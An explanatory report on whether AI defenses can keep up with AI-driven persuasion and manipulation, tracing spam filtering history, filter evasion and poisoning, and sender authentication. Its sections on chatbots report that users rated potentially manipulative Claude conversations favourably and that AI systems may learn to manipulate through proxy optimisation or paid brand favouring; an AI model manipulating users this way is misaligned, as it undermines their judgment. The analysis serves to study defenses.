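# Whether AI Defenses Can Keep Pace with AI Persuasion and Manipulation

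## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Criminals, companies and political campaigners use artificial intelligence to write messages that change what people believe, buy or reveal. Mailbox providers, online platforms and researchers use it to detect such messages, block them, or warn the people who receive them. Whether the defenders can keep up depends on what security researchers call the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker gains from a given effort with how much a defender prevents with the same effort. AI affects both sides of that comparison, because a model that can write convincing messages can also analyze them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave open which side AI helps more in the related field of cyberattacks. They say one handicap for defenders in critical sectors is that a tool has to be reliable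 before anyone can adopt it, and there are no standard ways to check that, while attackers can use whatever works.

### Spam as the hopeful case

People who expect defense to hold usually begin with the example of spam, unsolicited mail sent in bulk. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007), who built and tested mail filters, put spam at about 10 percent of all mail in 1998 and as much as 80 percent by the time they wrote, yet judged that the problem had stabilized for users. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, found that spam still made up 44.99 percent of the world's mail traffic in 2025. Its count includes malware, scams and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access). According to the company's longer report, *Spam and phishing in 2025*, the share passed half in November and December.

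People came to mind spam less. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007), a telephone survey of American adults, found that 18 percent of email users called spam a big problem, down from 25 percent in 2003, while the share who called it no problem at all rose from 16 to 28 percent. Yet over roughly the same years, more of them noticed spam increasing in their personal accounts. Filters helped, since 71 percent of email users had one from their provider or employer. Pew also credited a fall in pornographic spam, the kind that upset people most, and users who had learned how to handle the rest. But fraud remained a problem. The share of users who had received a request for personal financial information was 36 percent, against 35 percent two years before, and 55 percent said spam had made them trust email less, about as many as in 2003.

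Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize from this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the sender wants it for marketing or phishing, because the harm lies in how the sender combines many innocent-looking steps. Limits on the model that writes the email will therefore either obstruct honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Protection has to come after the email is written, through mail scanning, browser warnings, operating-system security and staff training. These defenses became effective over decades of use against human attackers, and AI can strengthen them.

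Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that powerful AI often favors defenders, who can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before anyone exploits them. This step in their argument comes from software security and transfers least well to persuasion, because an email provider can patch its servers but can't patch its users' susceptibility to manipulation. The essay also treats social media as an exception to the pattern of industries becoming safer. It says that market forces there arguably failed to align revenue with public benefit, and that harm is so hard to attribute to a product that even the research remains contested. Whether defenses can keep pace therefore depends a good deal on who is doing the influencing and how.

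### Persuasion, manipulation and the company in between

In this report, persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does. A doctor who explains a drug's trial results to a patient is persuading, and so is a company that advertises on a billboard. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment. A caller who claims that a grandson is in jail and needs bail within the hour is manipulating, because the story is false and the deadline leaves no time to check it.

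Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind make much the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion and nudging separately. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, while nudging changes how the options are arranged, as when a canteen puts the fruit at eye level.

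The definition of manipulation is hard to apply. The usual test is concealment, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls "hidden influence" the most influential view in the field but gives the guilt trip as a counterexample. A parent who sighs that nobody ever visits hides nothing, yet the sigh works through guilt and gives no reason to visit. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus definition, though notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Definitions have not become much more precise since then, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly. The choice of definition matters because a filter needs a rule, and a rule based on covertness will catch different messages from one based on harm.

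A filter is an automatic system that blocks, demotes or flags messages before a person acts on them. Email spam filters are a familiar example. An intermediary is the company that runs the channel between sender and recipient, such as Google for a Gmail message, the platform for an advertisement, or the operator for a chatbot conversation. Intermediaries run most filters because they see the traffic of millions of people at once and can act before anyone opens a message.

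This arrangement suits the recipient of a phishing message, because the manipulator is an outsider and a provider that lets fraud through risks losing its users. The intermediary's interests are less aligned with the user's when it earns money from influence. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI chat conversations or to deploy AI sales agents on their own websites. If an operator takes payment to have its chatbot favor one brand of running shoe, that operator controls both the sales pitch and any filter that might catch it. The pitch need not be manipulative, but if it is, the user has to look for protection elsewhere, from a tool of their own, a competitor or a regulator.

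Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, such as clicks for satisfied customers. A proxy-optimizing system is trained or tuned to raise the proxy, whatever that does to the real goal. For example, if a video app is tuned for minutes watched and worried viewers watch longer, the tuning will favor worrying videos, even though no engineer intended that. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2019 about machines that pursue what people can measure instead of what they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes the narrower point that, without reliable measurement, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate unintentionally.

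Some evidence from chatbots suggests that a proxy can diverge from the user's interest. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. In a separate set of chats on which users had given feedback, those flagged as moderate or severe cases received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the average chat. Training a model only to collect thumbs-up could therefore make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues also raise a more innocent explanation, that some people may really want to defer to an adviser. In either case, a defender has no sender to block and would have to change the measure the system is trained to raise, which only its developer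 can do directly.

### Three ways to measure keeping pace

The first thing to measure is the harm that reaches people. Google (2015) reported that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the mail in the average Gmail inbox. In *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Google now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. Google is describing its own product, but even if these figures are accurate, up to about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute could still get through across all Gmail accounts. The harm depends on what those messages are, since one false invoice that a company pays can do more damage than a million advertisements for pills.

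Counting messages can also mislead. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues had a model argue for one side of a question on public policy, finance or health, and in some conditions told it to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. A filter could therefore remove most visibly manipulative messages and still leave much of the influence in place.

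Defense also takes continual work because of adaptation, the changes each side makes in response to the other. A filter that nobody updates gets worse. In 2007 Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman reported that Hotmail, then Microsoft's mail service, asked more than 100,000 volunteers every day to label a message they had received as spam or good, so that its filters could learn from fresh examples. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can organize that, but a small company with its own mail server has to buy protection from someone who can.

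Defenses also lose legitimate messages. In 2015, Google put the share of wanted mail landing in the spam folder at under 0.05 percent. Those messages still exist, but they are as good as gone for people who don't check the folder, and 46 percent of email users in the Pew survey said they almost never or never did. Filters can also block mail meant for defenders. APWG, an industry coalition that collects reports of phishing, says in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* that mail systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it. The number of spam campaigns in its records fell from 81,710 to 45,355 in a single quarter, but part of that drop may have come from filters blocking the reports rather than from a decline in spam.

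A defense can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A mailbox that accepts messages only from people in its owner's address book stops nearly all fraud by strangers and costs almost nothing to run, but it also blocks genuine messages, such as a job offer or a note from a long-lost cousin. A finance department that calls a known number to confirm every payment request may let very little fraud through and lose no genuine invoices, but the calls take staff time.

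### Error rates when the bad messages are rare

These measures depend on two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful message that a filter lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate message that it treats as harmful. Most filters score each message and act on those above a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter catches more harmful messages but also flags more legitimate ones. Raising it reduces both. Operators of spam filters have tended to set the threshold high, so that the filter acts only on messages that are almost certainly spam.

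How useful a flag is depends on these error rates and, heavily, on how common bad messages are. The table below shows 1,000 messages passing through a filter that catches 99 percent of bad messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good ones. In the first column, the share of bad messages is close to Kaspersky's figure for world mail. In the second, only one message is bad.

| | 450 bad in 1,000 | 1 bad in 1,000 |
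|---|---|---|
| Bad messages caught | 445.5 | 0.99 |
| Bad messages missed | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Good messages wrongly flagged | 0.55 | 0.999 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 0.1% | about 50% |

The filter is the same in both columns. Let *p* be the share of messages that are bad, *c* the share of bad messages caught, and *f* the share of good messages flagged. The share of flags that are right is then *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is near one half, a small *f* has little effect on this share. When *p* is as small as *f*, there are about as many false alarms as correct flags.

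In the first column, the 4.5 messages missed at a 99 percent catch rate would make up about 0.8 percent of the delivered mail, eight times the ceiling Google reported for Gmail in 2015. To get under that ceiling with this mix of mail, a filter has to catch almost 99.9 percent of spam, roughly the rate Google now advertises. Mail filters can reach such rates without overwhelming people with false alarms partly because spam is so abundant.

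Manipulation in conversation looks more like the second column. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem that Sharma and colleagues measured, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If the rate were one in 1,000 and an operator ran the filter above over all 1.5 million conversations, it would correctly flag 1,485 and wrongly flag about 1,500. The published rate also came from an automated rating system, so the same arithmetic applies to that estimate. For flags to be as trustworthy as in the spam example, the filter could wrongly flag only about one good conversation in 800,000, which is about 800 times lower than its current rate. Otherwise, the operator can pay people to review every flag, which makes defense more expensive, or raise the threshold for flagging and miss more of the cases that matter.

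All of this assumes that someone can say which messages are bad. Recipients can usually recognize spam, but careful people disagree about what counts as manipulation. When manipulation is rare, even a little disagreement can produce more disputed messages than clear cases. If two reviewers would disagree about one ordinary message in 100, then 999 ordinary messages would include about ten disputed ones, compared with a single clear case of manipulation. Bengio and colleagues note that this problem of definition makes it hard to monitor for manipulative output, and that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. Spam filters could rely on users for labels, since every click on "Report spam" gave them another example. But users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged Claude conversations, which suggests that training a chatbot's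 filter on user feedback could teach it to let manipulative messages through.

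## Learning spam filters and how spammers adapted, 1997–2008

Early spam filters used rules that programmers wrote by hand to discard messages with features typical of spam, such as a subject line in capitals. Simple rules caught a lot of spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that filtering on the word "click" alone caught 79.7 percent of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. But after six months of writing rules, he found the last few percent of spam very hard to recognize, and stricter rules wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

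SpamAssassin, a free, open-source filter, made rules less rigid by giving each one a score. According to *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010), the filter added up the scores of every rule a message matched and treated the message as spam if the total passed a threshold, usually 5. Graham complained that nobody, including the filter's developer, knew what such a score meant, or how many points a message should get for containing the word "sex".

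### The Naive Bayes filter

In 1997 David Heckerman and others at Microsoft Research began to replace hand-written spam rules with a program that learns from examples. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described the method. Losing a real message is usually much worse for a user than having to delete a piece of junk, so the researchers wanted a filter that estimates the probability that a message is junk and can act only when it is nearly certain.

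The program starts with a pile of spam and a pile of good mail that people have already sorted. For each word *w* it works out how often the word turns up in each pile and divides one rate by the other:

R(*w*) = P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | good)

Here P(*w* | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(*w* | good) is the share of good messages that do. When a new message arrives with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the filter multiplies their ratios together:

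odds of spam = P(spam) / P(good) × R(*w*₁) × R(*w*₂) × … × R(*w*ₙ)

The fraction P(spam) / P(good) is the prior odds, the odds that a message is spam before the filter looks at its words. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and "free" is ten times as likely to appear in spam as in good mail. A message containing "free" then has odds of 10 to 1 of being spam, a probability of about 91 percent. If "meeting" is ten times as likely to appear in good mail as in spam, its ratio is one tenth, and adding it to the message brings the odds back to 1 to 1. Programmers usually add the logarithms of these ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves. In base 10, "free" adds 1 to the message's total and "meeting" subtracts 1.

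The method is naive because it assumes that, within spam and within good mail, each word appears independently of the others. But "free" and "money" tend to occur together, so the filter partly counts the same clue twice and its probabilities come out too extreme. Sahami and colleagues admitted this but still found a threshold of 99.9 percent reasonable in practice. That threshold requires odds of more than 999 to 1. In the example above, three words as suspicious as "free" would just exceed it, at 1,000 to 1. If the sender added the word "meeting" once, the odds would fall to 100 to 1, or 99 percent, and the filter would deliver the message.

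Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk but also marked 6.6 percent of the good mail as junk. Adding about 35 typical phrases, such as "be over 21", helped only slightly. Adding about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender had a university address and what time the message arrived, helped more. With these, the filter caught 98.3 percent of the junk and marked no good mail as junk, though 251 messages are too few to show that such errors would stay rare. Brunton notes in *Spam*, a history of the practice, that spammers later sent attachments and forged or took over university addresses, which made some clues misleading.

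Graham reached the same idea separately. He later told Haskins, who interviewed him, that he had only invented a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. His program counted words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, and gave each word a spam probability *p* between 0.01 and 0.99. It counted every appearance in good mail twice, to protect legitimate messages. For a new message it took the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them:

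*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅))

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 97 percent probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 99 percent probability. With both words and no other evidence, the probability was 99.97 percent. The filter also found clues he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. These figures come from one man's mail, but Graham proposed that everyone have a filter trained on their own. The name of the programming language Lisp worked almost like a password for getting mail to him, and a spammer writing to millions of people could not know which word would work for each of them.

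Brunton attributes the essay's influence partly to the fact that Graham published code and invited improvements. Programmers started building on it within days. Graham's filter also produced fewer false positives, the mistakes people feared most. Brunton gives its false positive rate as 0.03 percent, compared with 1.16 percent for an earlier Bayesian filter.

Graham argued that even spammers who knew exactly how the filter worked would have to make their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail. That would leave room for little more than a bland sentence and a link, which would sell very little. But he had also found a spam message that got past his filter because it happened to mention Perl, Python and other programming terms common in his mail. Spammers soon began adding innocent words on purpose.

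### Disguised words, random text and pictures

Microsoft trained its first filters on mail from 20 people and then left them unchanged for many months, because words like "free" and "money" remained reliable signs of spam. As more people used filters, spammers looked for ways to hide those words from the software but not from the reader. One way was to write a letter as a numeric code, which the mail program displays as the letter. Another was to split the word with an HTML comment, which readers never see.

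Spammers evidently watched which tricks worked. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that character encoding fell from 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 to zero by 2004. The trick was easy to detect because honest senders hardly ever encode ordinary characters, and spammers gave it up soon after Microsoft and others began detecting it. Word-splitting can take many forms, some of them hard to detect, and it rose from 7 to 15 percent of spam over the same period.

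Calais Guerra and colleagues looked for the same pattern over a longer period by running six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. For every release except the newest, the rules it introduced matched less spam after it came out. The 2007 release had the best rules for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. Some of that drop would have happened even if no spammer had reacted, because developers write rules to fit the spam they already have. The evidence from individual tricks is also mixed. HTML disguises began to decline at the end of 2003, before the 2004 release that first included rules for them. Illegal characters in subject lines dipped after SpamAssassin began detecting them, then became more common and did not fade until after 2008. In 2010, older releases still had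 the best rules for about 40 percent of spam. Many spammers apparently never updated their methods, so providers had to keep their old defenses when they added new ones.

The spammers who did adapt put more work into their messages. In a 2004 talk, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared samples of Hotmail spam from about a year apart, according to conference notes from Apache (2004), the foundation behind SpamAssassin. The average number of tricks per message had risen from 1.33 to 1.73, and links to respectable websites, which spammers add to make a message look innocent, had gone from appearing in no spam to appearing in 10 percent of it. The disguises also became more elaborate. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, showed spam whose words appear only when the mail program lines up fragments of text in the cells of a table.

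Besides using word filters, email providers collected known spam from users' complaints and from trap accounts that should receive no legitimate mail, and they blocked new messages that resembled it. Spammers responded by putting random text into each copy so that no two were alike.

Spammers also put their sales pitch in images. Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the filter POPFile, already listed messages that contained only an image loaded from a website. Later versions surrounded the image with harmless random text, so that learning filters would count innocent words and matching filters would find no constant text to match. Providers then blocked most images that loaded from the web, so spammers put the image inside the message. When providers began matching the images, spammers varied them slightly from copy to copy or cut them into pieces that fitted together on the reader's screen.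 Software that reads text in images was too slow to run on mail servers. In 2007 Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman still considered these messages especially hard to identify automatically.

Anyone could open a Hotmail account, so spammers could also test a message before a bulk mailing by sending it to their own accounts and changing the wording until it got through. Some kept checking those accounts during the mailing and changed the message when copies stopped arriving.

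### Faster learning and several filters at once

Defenders responded mainly by collecting fresh examples and learning from them quickly. Hotmail's Feedback Loop program asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite explain in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* that Hotmail selected the volunteers at random and each day picked one message at random from each person's mail. Not everyone replied, but Hotmail still received tens of thousands of labeled messages a day. Complaints alone would have been a poorer source because they contain hardly any good mail, and a filter needs examples of both good mail and spam. Hulten and colleagues also had the impression that people reported spam more often when it was more offensive, so a filter trained on complaints would get too few examples of dull spam.

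Filters had to be retrained quickly because what they learned went out of date. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old, and Hotmail's engineers saw spammers adapt to some new filtering techniques within a week. By 2007 Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour.

Better algorithms also helped. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together, so that two words that usually appear side by side do not both get full credit. Logistic regression and a related method could halve the spam that got past Naive Bayes. Scott Yih of Microsoft Research cut the spam that got through by another 20 percent or more by training one filter to pick out difficult messages and a second only on those.

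Compression gave filter builders a way to catch spam that disguised its words. A compression program shrinks a file by using patterns from data it has already processed. The filter builder prepares one compression model from spam and another from good mail, then compresses each new message with both. If the spam model produces the smaller file, the message is probably spam. Because the method works on characters and never divides a message into words, splitting "free" in two does little to mislead it. In Cormack's tests it beat the usual learning methods, though he and his co-authors did not fully understand why. But the models were large and could contain fragments of real people's mail, so a company could not easily share them among its users.

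AOL found a way to match messages even when spammers added random text. According to Apache's notes, AOL's system fingerprinted a message by the words it shared with a fixed list. A random word could change that fingerprint, so AOL made several lists, each leaving out different words. An added word then changed only the fingerprints from lists that contained it, and the others could still match.

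Each of these methods had a weakness, but exploiting the weaknesses of two at once was harder. A spammer can beat a learning filter by finding one message that passes and sending it to everyone, but a matching filter recognizes the copies. To beat both, the spammer has to vary the copies and get every version past the learning filter. Apache's notes report that IBM tested its filters on about 173,000 messages. A single pattern-matching method caught 86 percent of spam while wrongly flagging fewer than one good message in 10,000. IBM's combined filter caught 96 percent within the same limit, reducing the share of spam that got through from 14 percent to 4 percent. The test used stored mail, so spammers had no chance to respond. Providers could also add blocklists of sending computers and checks on the sender's domain. Evasion was still possible, but it took more of the spammer's time, and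 the spam business depends on each message costing almost nothing.

### Spam filtering as a game

Researchers turned this idea of cost into a theory. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described filtering as a game between two players. The filter gains by sorting mail correctly and loses by making mistakes, most of all when it blocks good mail. The spammer starts with a message *x* and can change it into another message *x*′ at a cost W(*x*, *x*′), which might stand for effort, length or a weaker sales pitch. If delivery is worth G to him, he looks for the cheapest version that the filter will accept and sends it as long as

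W(*x*, *x*′) < G

If even the cheapest disguise that works would cost a spammer more than it would earn, he leaves the message as it is and the filter catches it. A defender can therefore succeed without recognizing every disguise, as long as the ones that work cost more than they earn.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list for linguists. A standard Naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the researchers added up to 20 well-chosen words to each spam message, as a spammer might, the same filter missed all 481. Their own filter accounted for such changes by working out which spam messages a spammer could easily have turned into the incoming message, then raising the probability that it was spam. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When they replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones,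 the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

These results come from favorable conditions. Brunton points out that a linguistics list is much narrower than anyone's real mail, which makes legitimate messages unusually easy to recognize. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs, but that the spammer does not know the filter has changed.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game between spammer and filter for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, the filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, and spammers dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again and spammers went back to adding them. Real spammers may have been doing something similar. In Cormack's evaluations, filters did about as well on new mail as on old, and he and his co-authors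 could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were only rotating their tricks.

A real spammer does not know the filter's weights and has to discover which words the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) measured how hard that is. They trained a Naive Bayes filter and one using maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages from Hotmail's Feedback Loop. They then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

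Adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them that filters treated them as a bad sign. Words that were much more common in news articles or other ordinary English than in spam worked much better. The most effective attacks used test messages. The spammer starts with a message that the filter accepts and changes it one word at a time toward a spam message until the filter blocks it. He then adds a single word to this barely blocked message and sends it again. If it gets through, the word is good. With a longer version of the procedure, he can also find the strongest good words.

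| How the spammer finds good words | Words needed against Naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public word lists, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first good words that testing finds | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests until the strongest words are known | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter let through 31 percent less spam than Naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to beat with test messages because it gave some words very large weights. A filter that does better on stored mail can therefore do worse once spammers start probing it. Probing is more worthwhile when the filter protects more accounts. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000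 accounts. Large providers had the most volunteers to learn from, but they were also the most worthwhile targets.

The only effective defense Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 62.5 to 99.9 percent. After the filters were retrained on 5,000 recent messages in which the spam contained the added words, they blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spam in this test drew on the same lists of good words. A spammer with a new list would have an advantage until the next retraining, and Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they were assuming, and hoping, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

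Retraining is itself open to attack, because spammers write part of the material that the filter learns from. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 how an attacker could exploit this in SpamBayes, a popular free filter. The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block good mail. When the attack messages contained 90,000 common words from online discussions and made up 1 percent of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misjudged 36 percent of good mail. A user who loses that much good mail will probably switch the filter off and then receive all the spam.

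The messages in that attack were enormous, and a provider might notice them. Supplying 1 percent of the training mail would also be difficult at a service like Hotmail, which could receive more than a billion spam messages a day. In a less conspicuous version, a company competing for a contract could send a customer spam containing its rivals' names and products, so that the filter later hides their bids. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words in a future message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targeted messages.

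Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had already described a proposal to ignore common words and give little weight to any word an attacker could easily guess. That weakens a dictionary attack, but a rival's product name is not a common word. Nelson and colleagues tested a different defense, which trains the filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse at sorting known mail. In a small trial, this caught every message from the dictionary attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because the damage appears only when the rival's bid arrives.

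### The verdict of 2007

In the early 2000s, it was unclear whether email would withstand spam. Fallows (2003) reported in *Spam*, a Pew Research Center study, that internet users thought spam was making email less reliable and less effective. In May 2006, the Taipei Times (2006) cited several surveys in which the amount of spam reaching inboxes had at least stabilized, although spam still made up roughly 70 percent of all email. A year later, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman judged that the problem had stabilized for users, but that filter builders were still in a continuous contest with spammers and spam would overwhelm inboxes without constant new work.

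Defenders could keep up that work because they had a quick way of finding out what was spam. Brunton estimates that refiling a misplaced spam message takes about four seconds. If labeling a message takes as long, 100,000 volunteers labeling one each per day would spend a total of about 110 hours a day, and Hotmail could use their answers to protect hundreds of millions of people. The labels were not perfect. Lowd and Meek set their filters to flag 10 percent of supposedly good mail, and explained that the figure looked so high partly because users made mistakes or disagreed about what spam was. But most people agreed about most messages, and occasional mistakes matter little across a million labels.

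The labels were reliable because people were judging their own mail. Brunton describes how Cormack and his colleague Thomas Lynam later tried to sort emails that American regulators had made public from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They had trouble with stock tips, sports betting pools and religious messages, and came to suspect that much of what they had marked as spam was ordinary office mail. They could not tell whether the sender and recipient knew each other, which the employees who first opened the messages would have known at once.

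## Checking who sent the mail, since 2003

A spammer can easily reword a message but has a harder time changing where it comes from. A mail server accepts a message only after exchanging several signals with the sending computer, so that computer needs a working IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. If the recipient's provider refuses mail from that address, the spammer has to find another. Defenders therefore began to judge mail by its sender as well as its wording.

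### Blocklists and hijacked home computers

The simplest way to check who sent a message is with a blocklist, a shared list of addresses known to send spam. When a message arrives, the mail server looks up the sending address and refuses the message if the address is on the list. *homeless vikings*, a December 2006 history of the spam wars by Josephsen, a system administrator, dates the first email blocklists to 1997. Spammers were already sending their mail through open relays, servers that forwarded mail from anyone, so that it arrived from somebody else's address.

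Most blocklist operators updated their lists hourly. Some spammers had enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then switched to another. Others used home computers, whose addresses had no history of spam. Specialists infected these computers, linked them into a botnet (a network under one person's remote control) and rented them out. At least one charged $3 per computer per month. Josephsen cites a 2006 study by the security company IronPort, which found that 80 percent of spam came from hijacked computers. Internet providers could block the channel that home computers use to send mail, but one provider blocked only outgoing traffic. Spammers sent the outgoing half of each exchange through other machines and received the replies on the blocked computers, so the mail still seemed to come from them.

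Spammers could even send mail from IP addresses that nobody was using. Routers, which direct internet traffic, locate addresses using announcements that networks make to one another, and some routers cannot or do not filter out false ones. A spammer can announce a large block of addresses, send mail from the idle ones and withdraw the announcement within 15 minutes. No blocklist will include those addresses. Josephsen reported that Anirudh Ramachandran and Nick Feamster had just published the first documented evidence of spammers doing this, and he concluded that any defense based on IP addresses would fail. He doubted that checking senders was worth continuing because, in his view, spammers had found no way around Bayesian filters in four years.

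Josephsen overrated the filters, which spammers were already getting past with innocent words and pictures. Blocklists also lasted longer than he predicted, and Gmail was still using an outside one in 2025. But he had a point about IP addresses, which reveal little about who is using the computer. An honest business that inherits a spammer's old address can find its own mail blocked, so defenders needed a form of identity that a sender would want to keep.

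### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the From line, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Sender authentication is a set of checks that a message comes from the internet domain it names, such as example.com. The main checks use the Domain Name System, a public directory in which each domain's owner controls the entries for that domain.

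SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, grew out of a 2002 paper by Paul Vixie. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server reads the return address used to report failed deliveries, fetches the list for that address's domain and checks whether the sending computer is on it. Readers rarely see this return address, and its domain can differ from the one in the From line. SPF can also fail for honest mail, such as a message that a university forwards to a former student, because the university's server is not on the original sender's list.

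With DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, the sending server uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message's text and some of its headers, then attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's directory entry and checks the signature. A valid signature means that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signature usually survives forwarding, but the signing domain, too, can differ from the one in the From line.

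DMARC ties these checks to the address that people see. The receiving server passes a message if the domain in the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a request for the server to deliver failed messages anyway, send them to the spam folder or reject them.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's own message, sent directly | pass | pass | pass |
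| The same message, forwarded unchanged | fail | pass | pass |
| A forgery of the bank's address, sent from a hijacked computer | fail | no signature | fail |
| A forgery of the bank's address, with the fraudster's domain as return address and signer | pass | pass | fail |
| A fraudster's message from his own domain | pass | pass | pass |

None of these checks shows whether the sender is honest. The fraudster in the last row has proved only that he controls his domain, whose name may look a lot like the bank's.

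Scammers can also get a reputable company to send the message for them. Kaspersky describes how they create a survey in Google Forms, put the scam in its description and submit the form, giving the victim's email address as the respondent's. Google then sends the victim a notification from its own servers, which looks authentic to most spam filters. Other scammers signed up with OpenAI, typed a fraudulent link or phone number into the field for an organization's name and added their victims as members, so that OpenAI's automatic invitations delivered the link or number.

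Spammers saw early on that they could pass such checks. When SenderID, a check similar to SPF, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published records proving that their mail came from those domains. By 2007 almost 40 percent of legitimate mail complied with SenderID.

Knowing the sender's identity still helped, because a provider can keep a record of how each domain behaves. If a shop has sent mail from the same domain for years and few recipients have complained, a filter can be lenient with it even when a message is full of words like "free". Without authentication, a spammer could forge the shop's address and benefit from its reputation. A spammer who authenticates a new domain gets no such benefit, and complaints will soon give the domain a bad record. A spammer can rent a new computer for ten cents a day but needs time to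 build a good reputation. Google rates the reputation of both domains and IP addresses, and senders can look up their own ratings in its Postmaster Tools dashboards.

### A few large providers set the rules

A provider can judge senders better if it sees more of their mail. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024), and IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* reports that three quarters of American email users use Gmail. When some of those users report a new spam campaign, Gmail can protect the rest. Google also scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, and 63 percent of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. A company with its own mail server would see only a tiny sample of them.

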